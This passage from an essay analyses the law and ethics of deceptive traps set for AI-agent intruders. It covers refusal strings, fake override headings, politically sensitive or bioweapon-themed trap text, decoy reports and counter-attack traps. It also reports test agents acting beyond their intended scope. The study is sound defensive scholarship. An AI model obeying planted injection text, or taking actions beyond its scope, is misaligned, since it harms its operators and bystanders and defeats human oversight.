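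Website terms are less reliable. American courts generally don't enforce terms that a visitor never accepted and had no reasonable chance to see, so a line at the foot of a page may not bind the operator of an agent that went straight to a file. An agent can accept terms by clicking a button, because most American states let automated programs form contracts without a person reviewing each step. The law is unsettled on whether this acceptance would cover an unusual term, such as one allowing the site to disable the agent.

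### The comparison with spring guns

The best-known American case about traps for thieves is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). After ten years of break-ins at an empty farmhouse, Edward and Bertha Briney tied a shotgun to a bed and wired the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it to hit an intruder in the stomach, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. They posted no warning about the gun. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door, and the shot blew away much of his lower leg. Katko pleaded guilty to larceny and was fined $50, but a jury awarded him $30,000 against the Brineys, and the court upheld the verdict.

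The court reasoned mainly that the law values human life and limb above property, so an owner can't use force likely to kill or seriously injure someone who only threatens property. This reasoning doesn't apply to a refusal string, which ordinarily injures nobody. Iowa later made it a crime to set a trap for people, but the offence in Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) covers only traps that can cause "serious injury". Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, applied the case to security robots, which are closer to its facts than refusal strings are because a robot can use force.

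The court also relied on a rule that an owner may not do with a device what the owner couldn't lawfully do in person. Refusal strings and false documents are consistent with that rule, because an employee who caught an intruder at the keyboard could refuse to give up a password, lie about where it was, or hand over a page of nonsense. Counter-attack traps break the rule, because the employee couldn't lawfully log in to the intruder's own computer. A warning banner wouldn't make such a trap lawful, since the court quoted with approval a passage stating that notice doesn't entitle an owner to inflict harm that would otherwise be unlawful.

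The most worrying part of the comparison for defenders is that a spring gun fires at whoever opens the door. The court listed an earlier Virginia case in which a gun set in a shoe repair shop killed a policeman who had opened the unlocked front door. A refusal string is just as indiscriminate, but a contractor losing a day's work is a much smaller harm than a death. The comparison therefore supports a duty to place trap strings carefully, but is far from enough to justify a ban.

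### What American law lets a defender record

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept the contents of electronic communications unless an exception applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* lists maximum penalties of five years in prison and a fine of $250,000, or $500,000 for an organisation. Victims can also sue.

An ordinary canary creates little risk under the Act because it records that someone opened an entry, not what anyone said. A fake service that keeps everything a visitor types collects the contents of communications. Its owner would normally rely on the consent exception, which lets a party to a communication record it unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The owner is presumably a party when a visitor types commands into the decoy. Some states, including California, require everyone's consent to record confidential conversations,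 and it is unclear how those laws apply to an agent's commands.

The consent exception is much weaker if the intruder uses the decoy as a relay to reach someone else, because the owner is then recording other people's messages. The owner might turn to the provider exception in section 2511(2)(a)(i) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2023), which lets the provider of a communications service intercept messages when this is a necessary part of protecting its rights or property. A company has a good case if it watches an intruder for an hour while it closes the hole, but it will struggle to call the recording necessary if it leaves the relay open for a month to study the intruder. A decoy with no real users also may not count as a communications service, which the exception requires.

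The computer-trespasser exception gives little help to a company acting alone. Congress added it in 2001 so that victims could bring in the police to watch an intruder. It applies only to someone acting "under color of law", meaning with government authority, who is conducting a lawful investigation. The owner has to authorise the monitoring, which may capture only the trespasser's communications. The exception's definition of a trespasser also excludes anyone whom the owner knows to have a contract for access to any part of the computer. The contractor moving the freight company's database is therefore not a trespasser under that definition, even if its agent opens entries it should not have opened.

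Lance Spitzner, who founded the Honeynet Project, told eWeek that a honeypot's privacy risk grows if it collects more data or attracts innocent traffic. *Honeypot refresher*, a post on ICANN's NCAP-Discuss mailing list, describes legal advice about a proposed honeypot for misdirected internet traffic. The concern was that the honeypot would draw sensitive data out of private networks without the consent of their users or administrators. A fake AI service could also collect sensitive data without consent if a customer's misconfigured agent began sending it the customer's documents.

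### Personal data under European law

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, including a criminal. Sokol and colleagues (2017) treat IP addresses as the most important data that honeypots collect. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Breyer* (2016) that even a temporary IP address can be personal data if a website's operator has a lawful way to find out whose it is.

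A company therefore needs one of the GDPR's lawful bases for keeping the logs. An intruder won't consent, so the usual choice is "legitimate interests". The company must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and check that the person's rights don't outweigh it. The GDPR's preamble names network security as such an interest. Horák and colleagues (2019) used the same basis, with a similar proportionality test, for a platform for sharing security alerts between organisations. Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so a city council would need a different basis.

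Keeping the time, address and commands of an intrusion for a few months should easily meet the necessity test. Keeping the name of the attacker's AI model adds little privacy risk, since it describes a product. Keeping the operator's name is harder to justify because the freight company can block an intruder without it, though it may need the name for a police report. The name may also belong to the wrong person, such as the owner of a hijacked computer or a client mentioned in a hired tester's notes. A company that receives such details without asking for them can keep what it needs for the report and delete the rest. A trap built to extract them has to meet the necessity test before anyone plants it.

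The GDPR restricts private processing of data about criminal offences, but it is unclear how far this restriction applies to a company's logs of suspected attacks. Companies must also tell people that they hold data about them. An exception applies when telling them would defeat the purpose of the processing, but only if the data came from someone other than the person concerned. It is also unclear whether details volunteered by a person's AI agent count as coming from that person. A public privacy notice that mentions security monitoring reduces the risk either way.

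### What AI providers' terms allow

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, applies to "anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products or services". It probably doesn't cover a company merely planting a refusal string in its own secret store, because the attacker's harness submits the string later, from the attacker's account.

If the company's own agent opens the decoy, the company is the one submitting the text. Anthropic forbids using its products to design or produce biological weapons. A maintenance agent that comes across a paragraph about them does neither, and Anthropic states that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation". But Anthropic reserves the right to limit, suspend or terminate access if it *suspects* a violation, and it holds users responsible for what their agents do.

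Testing trap text is riskier than planting it, because the company then submits the string to Claude on purpose. Users may not "bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails" without Anthropic's permission, and the examples include prompt injection and instructing the model to produce harmful outputs. A string that makes Claude stop working could be said to interfere with its capabilities, and a string that asks for dangerous biology is an instruction to produce harmful output, even though the defender hopes for a refusal. The defender could argue that a refusal string triggers the guardrails rather than bypassing them. Anthropic hasn't published an answer on whether such tests are allowed. Opening a second account for them wouldn't solve the problem, because Anthropic also bans creating multiple accounts to avoid detection.

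OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, have a similar gap. They prohibit "circumventing our safeguards", which a refusal string doesn't do, but also "unsolicited safety testing", which could easily describe a company testing strings on OpenAI's models. Google's position is no clearer. Its help page on the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* gives prompt injections as an example of the attempts to bypass safety protections that Google's systems look for, and many refusal strings contain injection phrases.

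A defender should therefore ask for written permission before testing. Tracebit had what it calls a "cyber exception" from Anthropic, which covered only the Opus models and required Tracebit to use Claude Code. Anthropic now runs separate programmes for verified cybersecurity and life-sciences users. Permission to test hacking may not cover submitting text about biological weapons.

A mistake can affect more than one agent. OpenAI lets developers attach an identifier to each of their users, and its guidance for GPT-5 describes blocking identifiers linked to suspicious biological or chemical activity. OpenAI can't unblock an individual identifier, and the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI says it may notify the police in egregious cases. One accidental reading shouldn't lead to that, but a nightly job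 that keeps opening the same decoy could look like a user who keeps breaking the rules. Automatic retries on other companies' models would spread the problem to those accounts.

Mistaken suspensions happen. Tom's Hardware reported that a company with more than 60 Claude accounts lost access for 15 hours, apparently because of a false positive. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) records an AI incident that appears to be the same event. Nothing connects that event to a trap string. *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file* describes a slightly more relevant case. The banned user had one copy of Claude write instructions for another, lost access, and guessed that Anthropic's systems had mistaken the instructions for a prompt injection.

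A defender can appeal such a decision, and a dated record of its decoys would help explain the text. An outsider whose agent read that text has no such record and may not know why the provider flagged the account.

### What cloud providers' terms allow

The cloud company that stores the trap has its own rules. Amazon Web Services' *AWS Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) forbids using the service to encourage violence, or to violate the "security, integrity, or availability" of any computer system or software application. It does not ban text about biological weapons or politics as such. Read literally, the availability clause covers a string that stops an attacker's agent, because the agent is a software application. Amazon would probably not enforce the clause on behalf of someone breaking into its customer's account, but it can investigate and remove content that it considers a violation.

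Amazon Web Services (2022) publishes a separate policy for its Ningxia region in China, which a Chinese company operates. Customers there may not store content that Chinese law prohibits, including anything that "jeopardizes the honor and interests of the nation" or undermines national unity. Text on banned political subjects, the kind that Tracebit found most effective against Chinese models, would almost certainly break this rule. The policy has no exception for text in a private decoy. The customer could lose the content or the service, and the authorities could question employees in China about who wrote the text. A multinational that plants the same decoys everywhere should leave such text out of its Chinese systems.

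### Entrapment

Intruders can't sue a company for entrapment when they fall for its decoy, because entrapment is only a defence to a criminal charge. eWeek reported that many people mistakenly think they can. In American federal law, the defence applies when government agents induce someone to commit a crime that the person wasn't already disposed to commit.

A private company that plants a decoy on its own initiative isn't the state, so the entrapment defence normally fails at the first step. It would usually fail at the second too, because the decoy can't have induced a crime committed before the intruder saw it. An intruder who opens the freight company's fake secret has already used a stolen key to get into the account. English courts deal with entrapment by stopping the prosecution as an abuse of the court's process. They have left open whether a private person's conduct could justify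 this, but that conduct would have to be extremely bad.

This changes if the police run the trap or ask the company to run it. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court held the government responsible for inducement by an informer it was using but not paying. A company that plants decoys at an investigator's request could be in the informer's position, but one that only hands over its logs after an attack is not.

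Even then, offering an opportunity to commit a crime isn't inducement, and a police decoy that sits unadvertised in a network does no more than that. A trap would be easier to challenge if its text pleaded with the agent, offered rewards or kept urging it towards a worse offence. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the government had spent 26 months tempting a man by post and couldn't show that he was disposed to commit the crime before the mailings began.

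When an AI agent carries out an attack, the trap text influences the agent, but the operator is the one on trial. An operator who told an agent to break in and do as much damage as possible was plainly disposed to commit the crime. If an agent under test escaped and broke in against its developer's wishes, the developer would have a simpler defence than entrapment, because it never intended the intrusion. Entrapment is harder to judge when the operator asked for a limited search and the agent went further after reading text written by the police. No court appears to have decided whether persuading an agent counts as inducing its operator.

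Police involvement also makes the computer-trespasser exception available, which makes it easier to record the intruder. But constitutional limits on searches then apply, and a trap that collects information from the operator's own computer may need a warrant. A company that expects a prosecution should therefore agree with the police in advance on who designs the trap, and keep the text the agent read.

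## Whether it is right to deceive an automated intruder

An intruder has no legal right to genuine passwords, but a lawful trap can still be morally wrong. That depends largely on whom it deceives, which may be the attacking model, the person running that model, or someone else whose agent happens to read the false text.

### What counts as lying to a machine

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out a traditional definition of lying. A person lies by making a statement to another person that the speaker believes is false, intending the other person to believe it. Nobody can lie to a robot under this definition, because the addressee has to be a person. People can still lie to each other through machines, for example by typing false answers into a cash machine.

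On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This doesn't require a statement, so a man who wears a police uniform but isn't an officer can deceive people without lying to them. The victim only has to be capable of having beliefs, as dogs and infants may be. Deception also has to succeed, so an agent that recognises a decoy and opens it anyway, as some models have done in tests, hasn't been deceived.

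A decoy password, like the police uniform, can deceive without making a statement, although a label such as "administrator password" comes close to a false one. If a human intruder believes the label, the company has deceived that person and arguably lied to them. If an agent alone reads it, the company has deceived someone only if the agent's operator comes to believe the password is real, or if a model can have beliefs, which philosophers dispute.

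Tracebit's fake penetration-test report contains false statements, since it labels real targets as canaries, but it reads as though written for the company's own staff. The encyclopedia discusses a similar case, in which two people who know that the FBI is tapping their phone mention a false pick-up time. On the traditional definition of lying, they deceive the FBI's agents but don't lie to them, because they are speaking to each other. The fake report may not count as a lie for the same reason, but that hardly makes it more honest.

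A refusal string may involve neither lying nor deception, because a bare request for forbidden material asserts nothing and can stop a model without giving it a false belief. Some philosophers also hold that deception must work through evidence, so causing a false belief with an electric shock wouldn't count. Text that makes a model produce garbage is much more like the shock than a false report. With such text, the moral question is whether the defender may interfere with the agent at all.

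Refusal strings usually come with some deception. The decoy entry is itself fake, and some of Tracebit's examples include a false heading presented as an override of the system's instructions.

### Who could complain

Rowe (2008) argues in *The ethics of deception in cyberspace* that software acts as its programmer's agent, so the programmer is responsible when the software deceives. By similar reasoning, a defender who deceives an attacking agent is mainly deceiving its operator. For example, the operator may read in the agent's final report that the remaining targets are canaries, and believe it.

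The model itself could have a complaint only if it has interests, which nobody has established. While stuck in one of Tracebit's traps, GLM 5.3 wrote that "the treadmill MUST end somewhere." The sentence is weak evidence that GLM felt anything, because a model can learn to sound frustrated from human text.

A bystander has a much better complaint. Suppose an auditor's agent reads the fake report and leaves real weaknesses off its list. Many philosophers would say that the company misled the auditor without deceiving them, because it never meant to fool them, but the auditor's client is equally exposed whether or not it counts as deception.

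Rowe judges a policy of deception by whether its net benefit to society exceeds that of not deceiving. He approves of honeypots because everyone who uses one, apart from its administrator, is malicious. He also approves of making ordinary machines look like honeypots, since only the most malicious users would look for the signs. Both judgments assume that honest users don't go exploring, but honest AI agents do. Any of them can read the fake report, which uses plain language to make real targets look like decoys.

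Rowe also counts lost trust as a harm. If false security reports become common, agents will have reason to doubt true ones. Something similar happened in the RedHerring experiment, where the agent found fewer real flaws after it was warned about decoys.

### The argument from self-defence

Rowe's test can permit harm to a few innocent people if enough others benefit. An argument from self-defence sets stricter limits. Himma (2004), in *The Ethics of Tracing Hacker Attacks through the Machines of Innocent Persons*, states a "Defense Principle" that he thinks most cultures accept. Applied to a trap, the argument runs as follows:

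1. The agent is carrying out a wrongful attack.
2. The trap is necessary to repel the attack or prevent harm from it.
3. The trap's force is proportional to the force of the attack.
4. The defender directs the trap at those responsible for the attack, and it is likely to harm only them.
5. The defender may therefore use the trap.

Himma adds that people may act on such a principle only if they have adequate reason to believe that its conditions hold.

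**Wrongful attack.** An agent may attack without its operator intending it to. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes official tests in which agents took 19 actions outside the intended scope, in 10 of 122 runs. The argument still applies in such cases, because Himma allows proportional force against an innocent attacker, such as someone too mentally ill to be responsible. A company may stop an escaped test agent for the same reason.

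A company that plants a refusal string is less able to know it is under attack than a person who can see a mugger, because it plants the string months before anything reads it. It therefore needs evidence about who is likely to open the entry containing it, such as a trial with an ordinary canary. Mantis avoids most of this problem by waiting until the visitor has exploited a decoy.

A critic can object that the trap would be unnecessary if the company had fixed its permissions. This objection is fair against an owner who knowingly leaves a security gap open, but weaker against one who has done competent work. Once an attack begins, blocking the stolen key may also make the trap unnecessary, but only if someone is available to do it.

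Self-defence can't justify traps that only identify an intruder, because they don't repel the attack. Himma makes this point about "invasive tracebacks", which trace an attack by entering the computers it came through. A canary is morally much like a security camera. It uses no force and enters nobody's computer, so it doesn't need to be justified as self-defence.

**Proportionality.** A refusal string only interrupts an attacker's run, which is a trivial harm compared with the theft of a customer database. The harm from a counter-attack is harder to estimate. Himma argues in *Targeting the innocent* (2004) that victims usually can't predict the effects of aggressive countermeasures well enough to know that the good will outweigh the harm to innocent people.

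Steptoe's *The Hackback Debate* defends a more careful kind of counter-attack. It argues that wrecking an attacker's machine would be foolish, because defenders gain more by using their access to gather intelligence. It also rejects the charge of vigilantism, since governments can set rules for private defenders and discipline those who break them, as they do with private investigators.

Only gathering information reduces the damage, but it also weakens the appeal to self-defence because it doesn't stop the attack. Shutting the attacking machine down may stop it but could cause harm that is hard to foresee. For the comparison with private investigators to hold, counter-attack traps would also need a system of supervision, which doesn't yet exist.

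**Discrimination.** Rowe's and Himma's tests conflict most sharply over false positives. In the earlier invented example, a trap was worth having when each mistake did little damage, even though nearly all the sessions that triggered it were harmless. That trap would pass Rowe's test but fail Himma's, because nearly everyone it harms is innocent.

Consent settles part of this conflict. A company may risk interrupting its own maintenance agent, and a contractor can accept the same risk in exchange for the work. But a customer whose agent is caught in the trap has not agreed to that risk. For outsiders, Himma's limit seems right to me as a moral standard only where the harm is more than trivial, since few people would call a brief, reversible interruption an attack on their rights.

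David Dittrich is a security researcher who has written about active response since 2000. In the Honeynet Project's *No, Executing Offensive Actions Against Our Adversaries Really Does Have High Risk* (2012), he writes that analogies with self-defence almost always fail, and that people who use them often leave out responsibility and accountability. A company can meet part of this criticism by naming someone to approve each trap, review what it hits and answer to anyone it harms.

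### When entering an innocent person's computer might be justified

Himma also considers a "Necessity Principle", which can justify infringing an innocent person's rights. Suppose an attacker standing on an absent neighbour's land is throwing petrol bombs at a house with a child inside. The child's parent may enter that land if there is no other way to stop the attack. The good at stake must greatly outweigh the right infringed, the act must be reasonably likely to succeed, and the parent must otherwise respect the neighbour's rights.

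Himma concluded in 2004 that invasive tracebacks usually fail this test. He accepted that catching a criminal could outweigh a minor digital trespass, and that the police were often too slow. But skilled attackers worked through chains of hijacked computers, so a traceback was unlikely to reach the culprit. He acknowledged that better technology might change his conclusion.

Mantis is better in one respect, because it reaches the agent's machine without a traceback. But if that machine has been hijacked, the defender would still have to break into other machines to reach the operator. A defender who sets the trap in advance also can't know whether the attack will threaten anything as important as a child's life.

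### Offensive and dangerous-sounding text

Tracebit looked for text that models treat as unsafe but that was "not completely deplorable", so that it would be comfortable keeping the text in its own systems. It doesn't say what it rejected. Abuse aimed at an ethnic group might also trigger guardrails, but an employee from that group could open the file. A company should therefore consider whether it could justify the text to whoever finds it, as well as whether its security team is comfortable with it.

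Trap text could also do harm if a model obeyed it. Schneier's example is an order to explain how to make inhalable anthrax. A model without guardrails might try to answer, and the defender would then have prompted it to give its operator dangerous instructions. The added risk is small, because the operator could ask for them directly. A defender can still avoid it by choosing text that would be harmless if obeyed, such as the instruction to halt that Tracebit used on Qwen.

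### Choosing topics by a model's country

Against Chinese models, defenders can plant politically sensitive text, such as Schneier's example of a reference to "Tank Man", who stood in front of a line of tanks in Beijing in 1989. Such text is true and gives nobody a dangerous ability, so in that respect it is easier to justify than a request for anthrax.

One objection is that this treats people as suspects because of their nationality, but the string is aimed at a model and its provider, and people all over the world use Chinese models. A model's origin is also poor evidence of where an attacker comes from. The apparently Chinese group behind the September 2025 campaign used Claude, a US model. A company can reasonably choose a topic because it stops a particular model, but not because the company assumes that the model's users are hostile.

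Another objection is that the defender relies on censorship. One planted string doesn't make the censorship stricter, but it could put an innocent person at risk. If a legitimate user in China runs an agent that reads the string, the agent sends banned political text to a Chinese provider from that user's account. No such case appears to be on record, and the provider might only return an error. But the user could face something worse than a few hours of lost work, and didn't choose to take that risk. A company with Chinese staff, customers or contractors has a strong reason to use a different string.

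### Relying on a weakness that developers want to fix

Many traps depend on models being influenced by text they were only supposed to read. The same weakness harms honest users. The AI Now Institute showed that when people used agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check outside software for security problems, attackers could use prompt injection to run malicious code through those agents. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, by contrast, openly present their defence as "leveraging LLM vulnerabilities".

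A company that sells such a defence has a conflict of interest, because it may lose business when developers fix the weakness. But planting a trap based on a publicly known flaw doesn't prevent a fix, and developers have a much larger incentive to protect their paying customers than to preserve traps for attackers.

Keeping a newly discovered flaw secret would be harder to justify. If a security company finds text that makes a popular model run hidden commands, every honest user of that model remains exposed until the developer learns of the flaw. The company should report it, even though a fix would disable its trap.

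Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) cites a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that developers may never properly fix prompt injection. If that is right, defenders who use the flaw have little effect on how long it lasts.

Refusal strings depend on guardrails reacting to a passage in a file as if the user had asked for it. Developers should make guardrails more precise, even though this would make refusal strings less effective, because it would help users such as a biologist whose agent summarises papers.

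Tracebit expects its research to enter models' training data before long, and says it will have to keep testing and revising its traps. It also argues that training a model to attack well but never fall for deception will be very difficult, though it admits that it is "naturally biased". The argument is plausible for false documents, since an agent exploring an unfamiliar network has to believe some of what it reads.

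### Telling people that traps exist

Zhu (2023), in *The Doctrine of Cyber Effect*, lists five principles for defensive deception: goodwill, deontology (acting from duty), no-harm, transparency and fairness. A company can be transparent by giving a general notice that its systems contain decoys, without revealing which entries are fake.

Such a notice lets contractors decide whether to accept the risk. It also warns attackers, and the main evidence on how they respond comes from human attackers. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the Tularosa study's data on 123 professional red-teamers, who each attacked a simulated network containing 50 real computers. Some networks also had 50 decoys, and some participants read that "there may be deception on the network."

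| Decoys on the network | Told of possible deception | Average alerts for one common exploit against real computers | Average successful exploits reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 3.87 | 8.4 |
| No | Yes | 3.82 | 4.8 |
| Yes | No | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.87 | 1.9 |

Participants who faced decoys and had been warned of possible deception made the least progress. Only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of those who faced decoys without a warning. The warning also drew some participants towards the decoys. Warned participants set off their first decoy alert after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the unwarned group, and one of them complained of wasting a lot of time looking for the deception.

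A warning without decoys had less certain effects. Some participants blamed their failures on deception that wasn't there, but the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that the warning alone hindered people. The participants also faced no punishment if caught, so a real criminal might be more cautious.

Ordinary warning banners have had less effect. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014) found that a banner shortened break-ins but didn't end them immediately or make them less frequent. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to research on crime prevention, rates such banners "Ineffective". Those banners didn't mention traps, so these findings are only a rough guide to banners that do.

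Tracebit found that a warning made the worst outcomes less likely, which suggests that notice needn't weaken a defence against AI attackers. Cox (2026), in *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, argues that agents which know about deception must use time and tokens reasoning about it, even if they never touch a canary. But Tracebit put its warning in the agent's instructions, and an agent may never see a notice on a company's website, or may give it less weight.

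A general notice therefore seems to have little downside for a defender and is fairer to legitimate users, but it has to be true. Rowe objects to organisations publicly claiming defences they don't have, because customers may underestimate their own risk and suppliers may waste time on products for a system that doesn't exist.

### Three traps in the same intrusion

Suppose an agent enters the freight company's cloud account, looking for customer records to hold for ransom. It runs on a server that its operator has hijacked from a dental practice, though nobody at the freight company knows this. The company could have planted a refusal string, a maze of false folders and puzzles, or a counter-attack trap.

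| Trap | Effect on the attack | Effect on the dental practice | If a contractor's agent triggers it instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal string | The agent stops, but the operator can restart it | Almost none | The job stops |
| Costly maze | The agent loses an hour or more, and the operator pays higher fees | Little from false folders, but code-cracking puzzles could slow the server | The contractor loses time and money, perhaps without seeing an error |
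| Counter-attack | The company may be able to shut the agent down | The company gains access to a server that may hold patients' records | The company breaks into the contractor's computer |

Denning and Strawser, who compare cyber defence with air defence, assess active defences by the scope and type of their effects and by their degree of cooperation and automation. All three traps act automatically, so they differ on the other criteria. The refusal string has the narrowest effects and deceives least. It is easy to justify if its text is harmless and the company has kept it away from ordinary work.

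The maze may protect the company for longer because the operator gets no clear sign that anything is wrong. It is worse for the contractor for the same reason, since they may pay for hours of useless work before noticing. The company can limit that harm by ending the maze after a fixed time and leaving out puzzles that use the visitor's computer. With those limits, a maze is a reasonable response to a serious theft.

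The counter-attack fails on discrimination, because the dental practice and its patients have done nothing wrong and the company can't find out whose server it is until it has broken in. The company could also stop the theft by revoking the stolen key. The case for entering the server would be much better if a person were watching a different attack and knew that it was about to shut off a hospital's ventilators and that nothing else would stop it in time. A company that sets an automatic trap months earlier lacks that kind of knowledge, which Himma's parent has.
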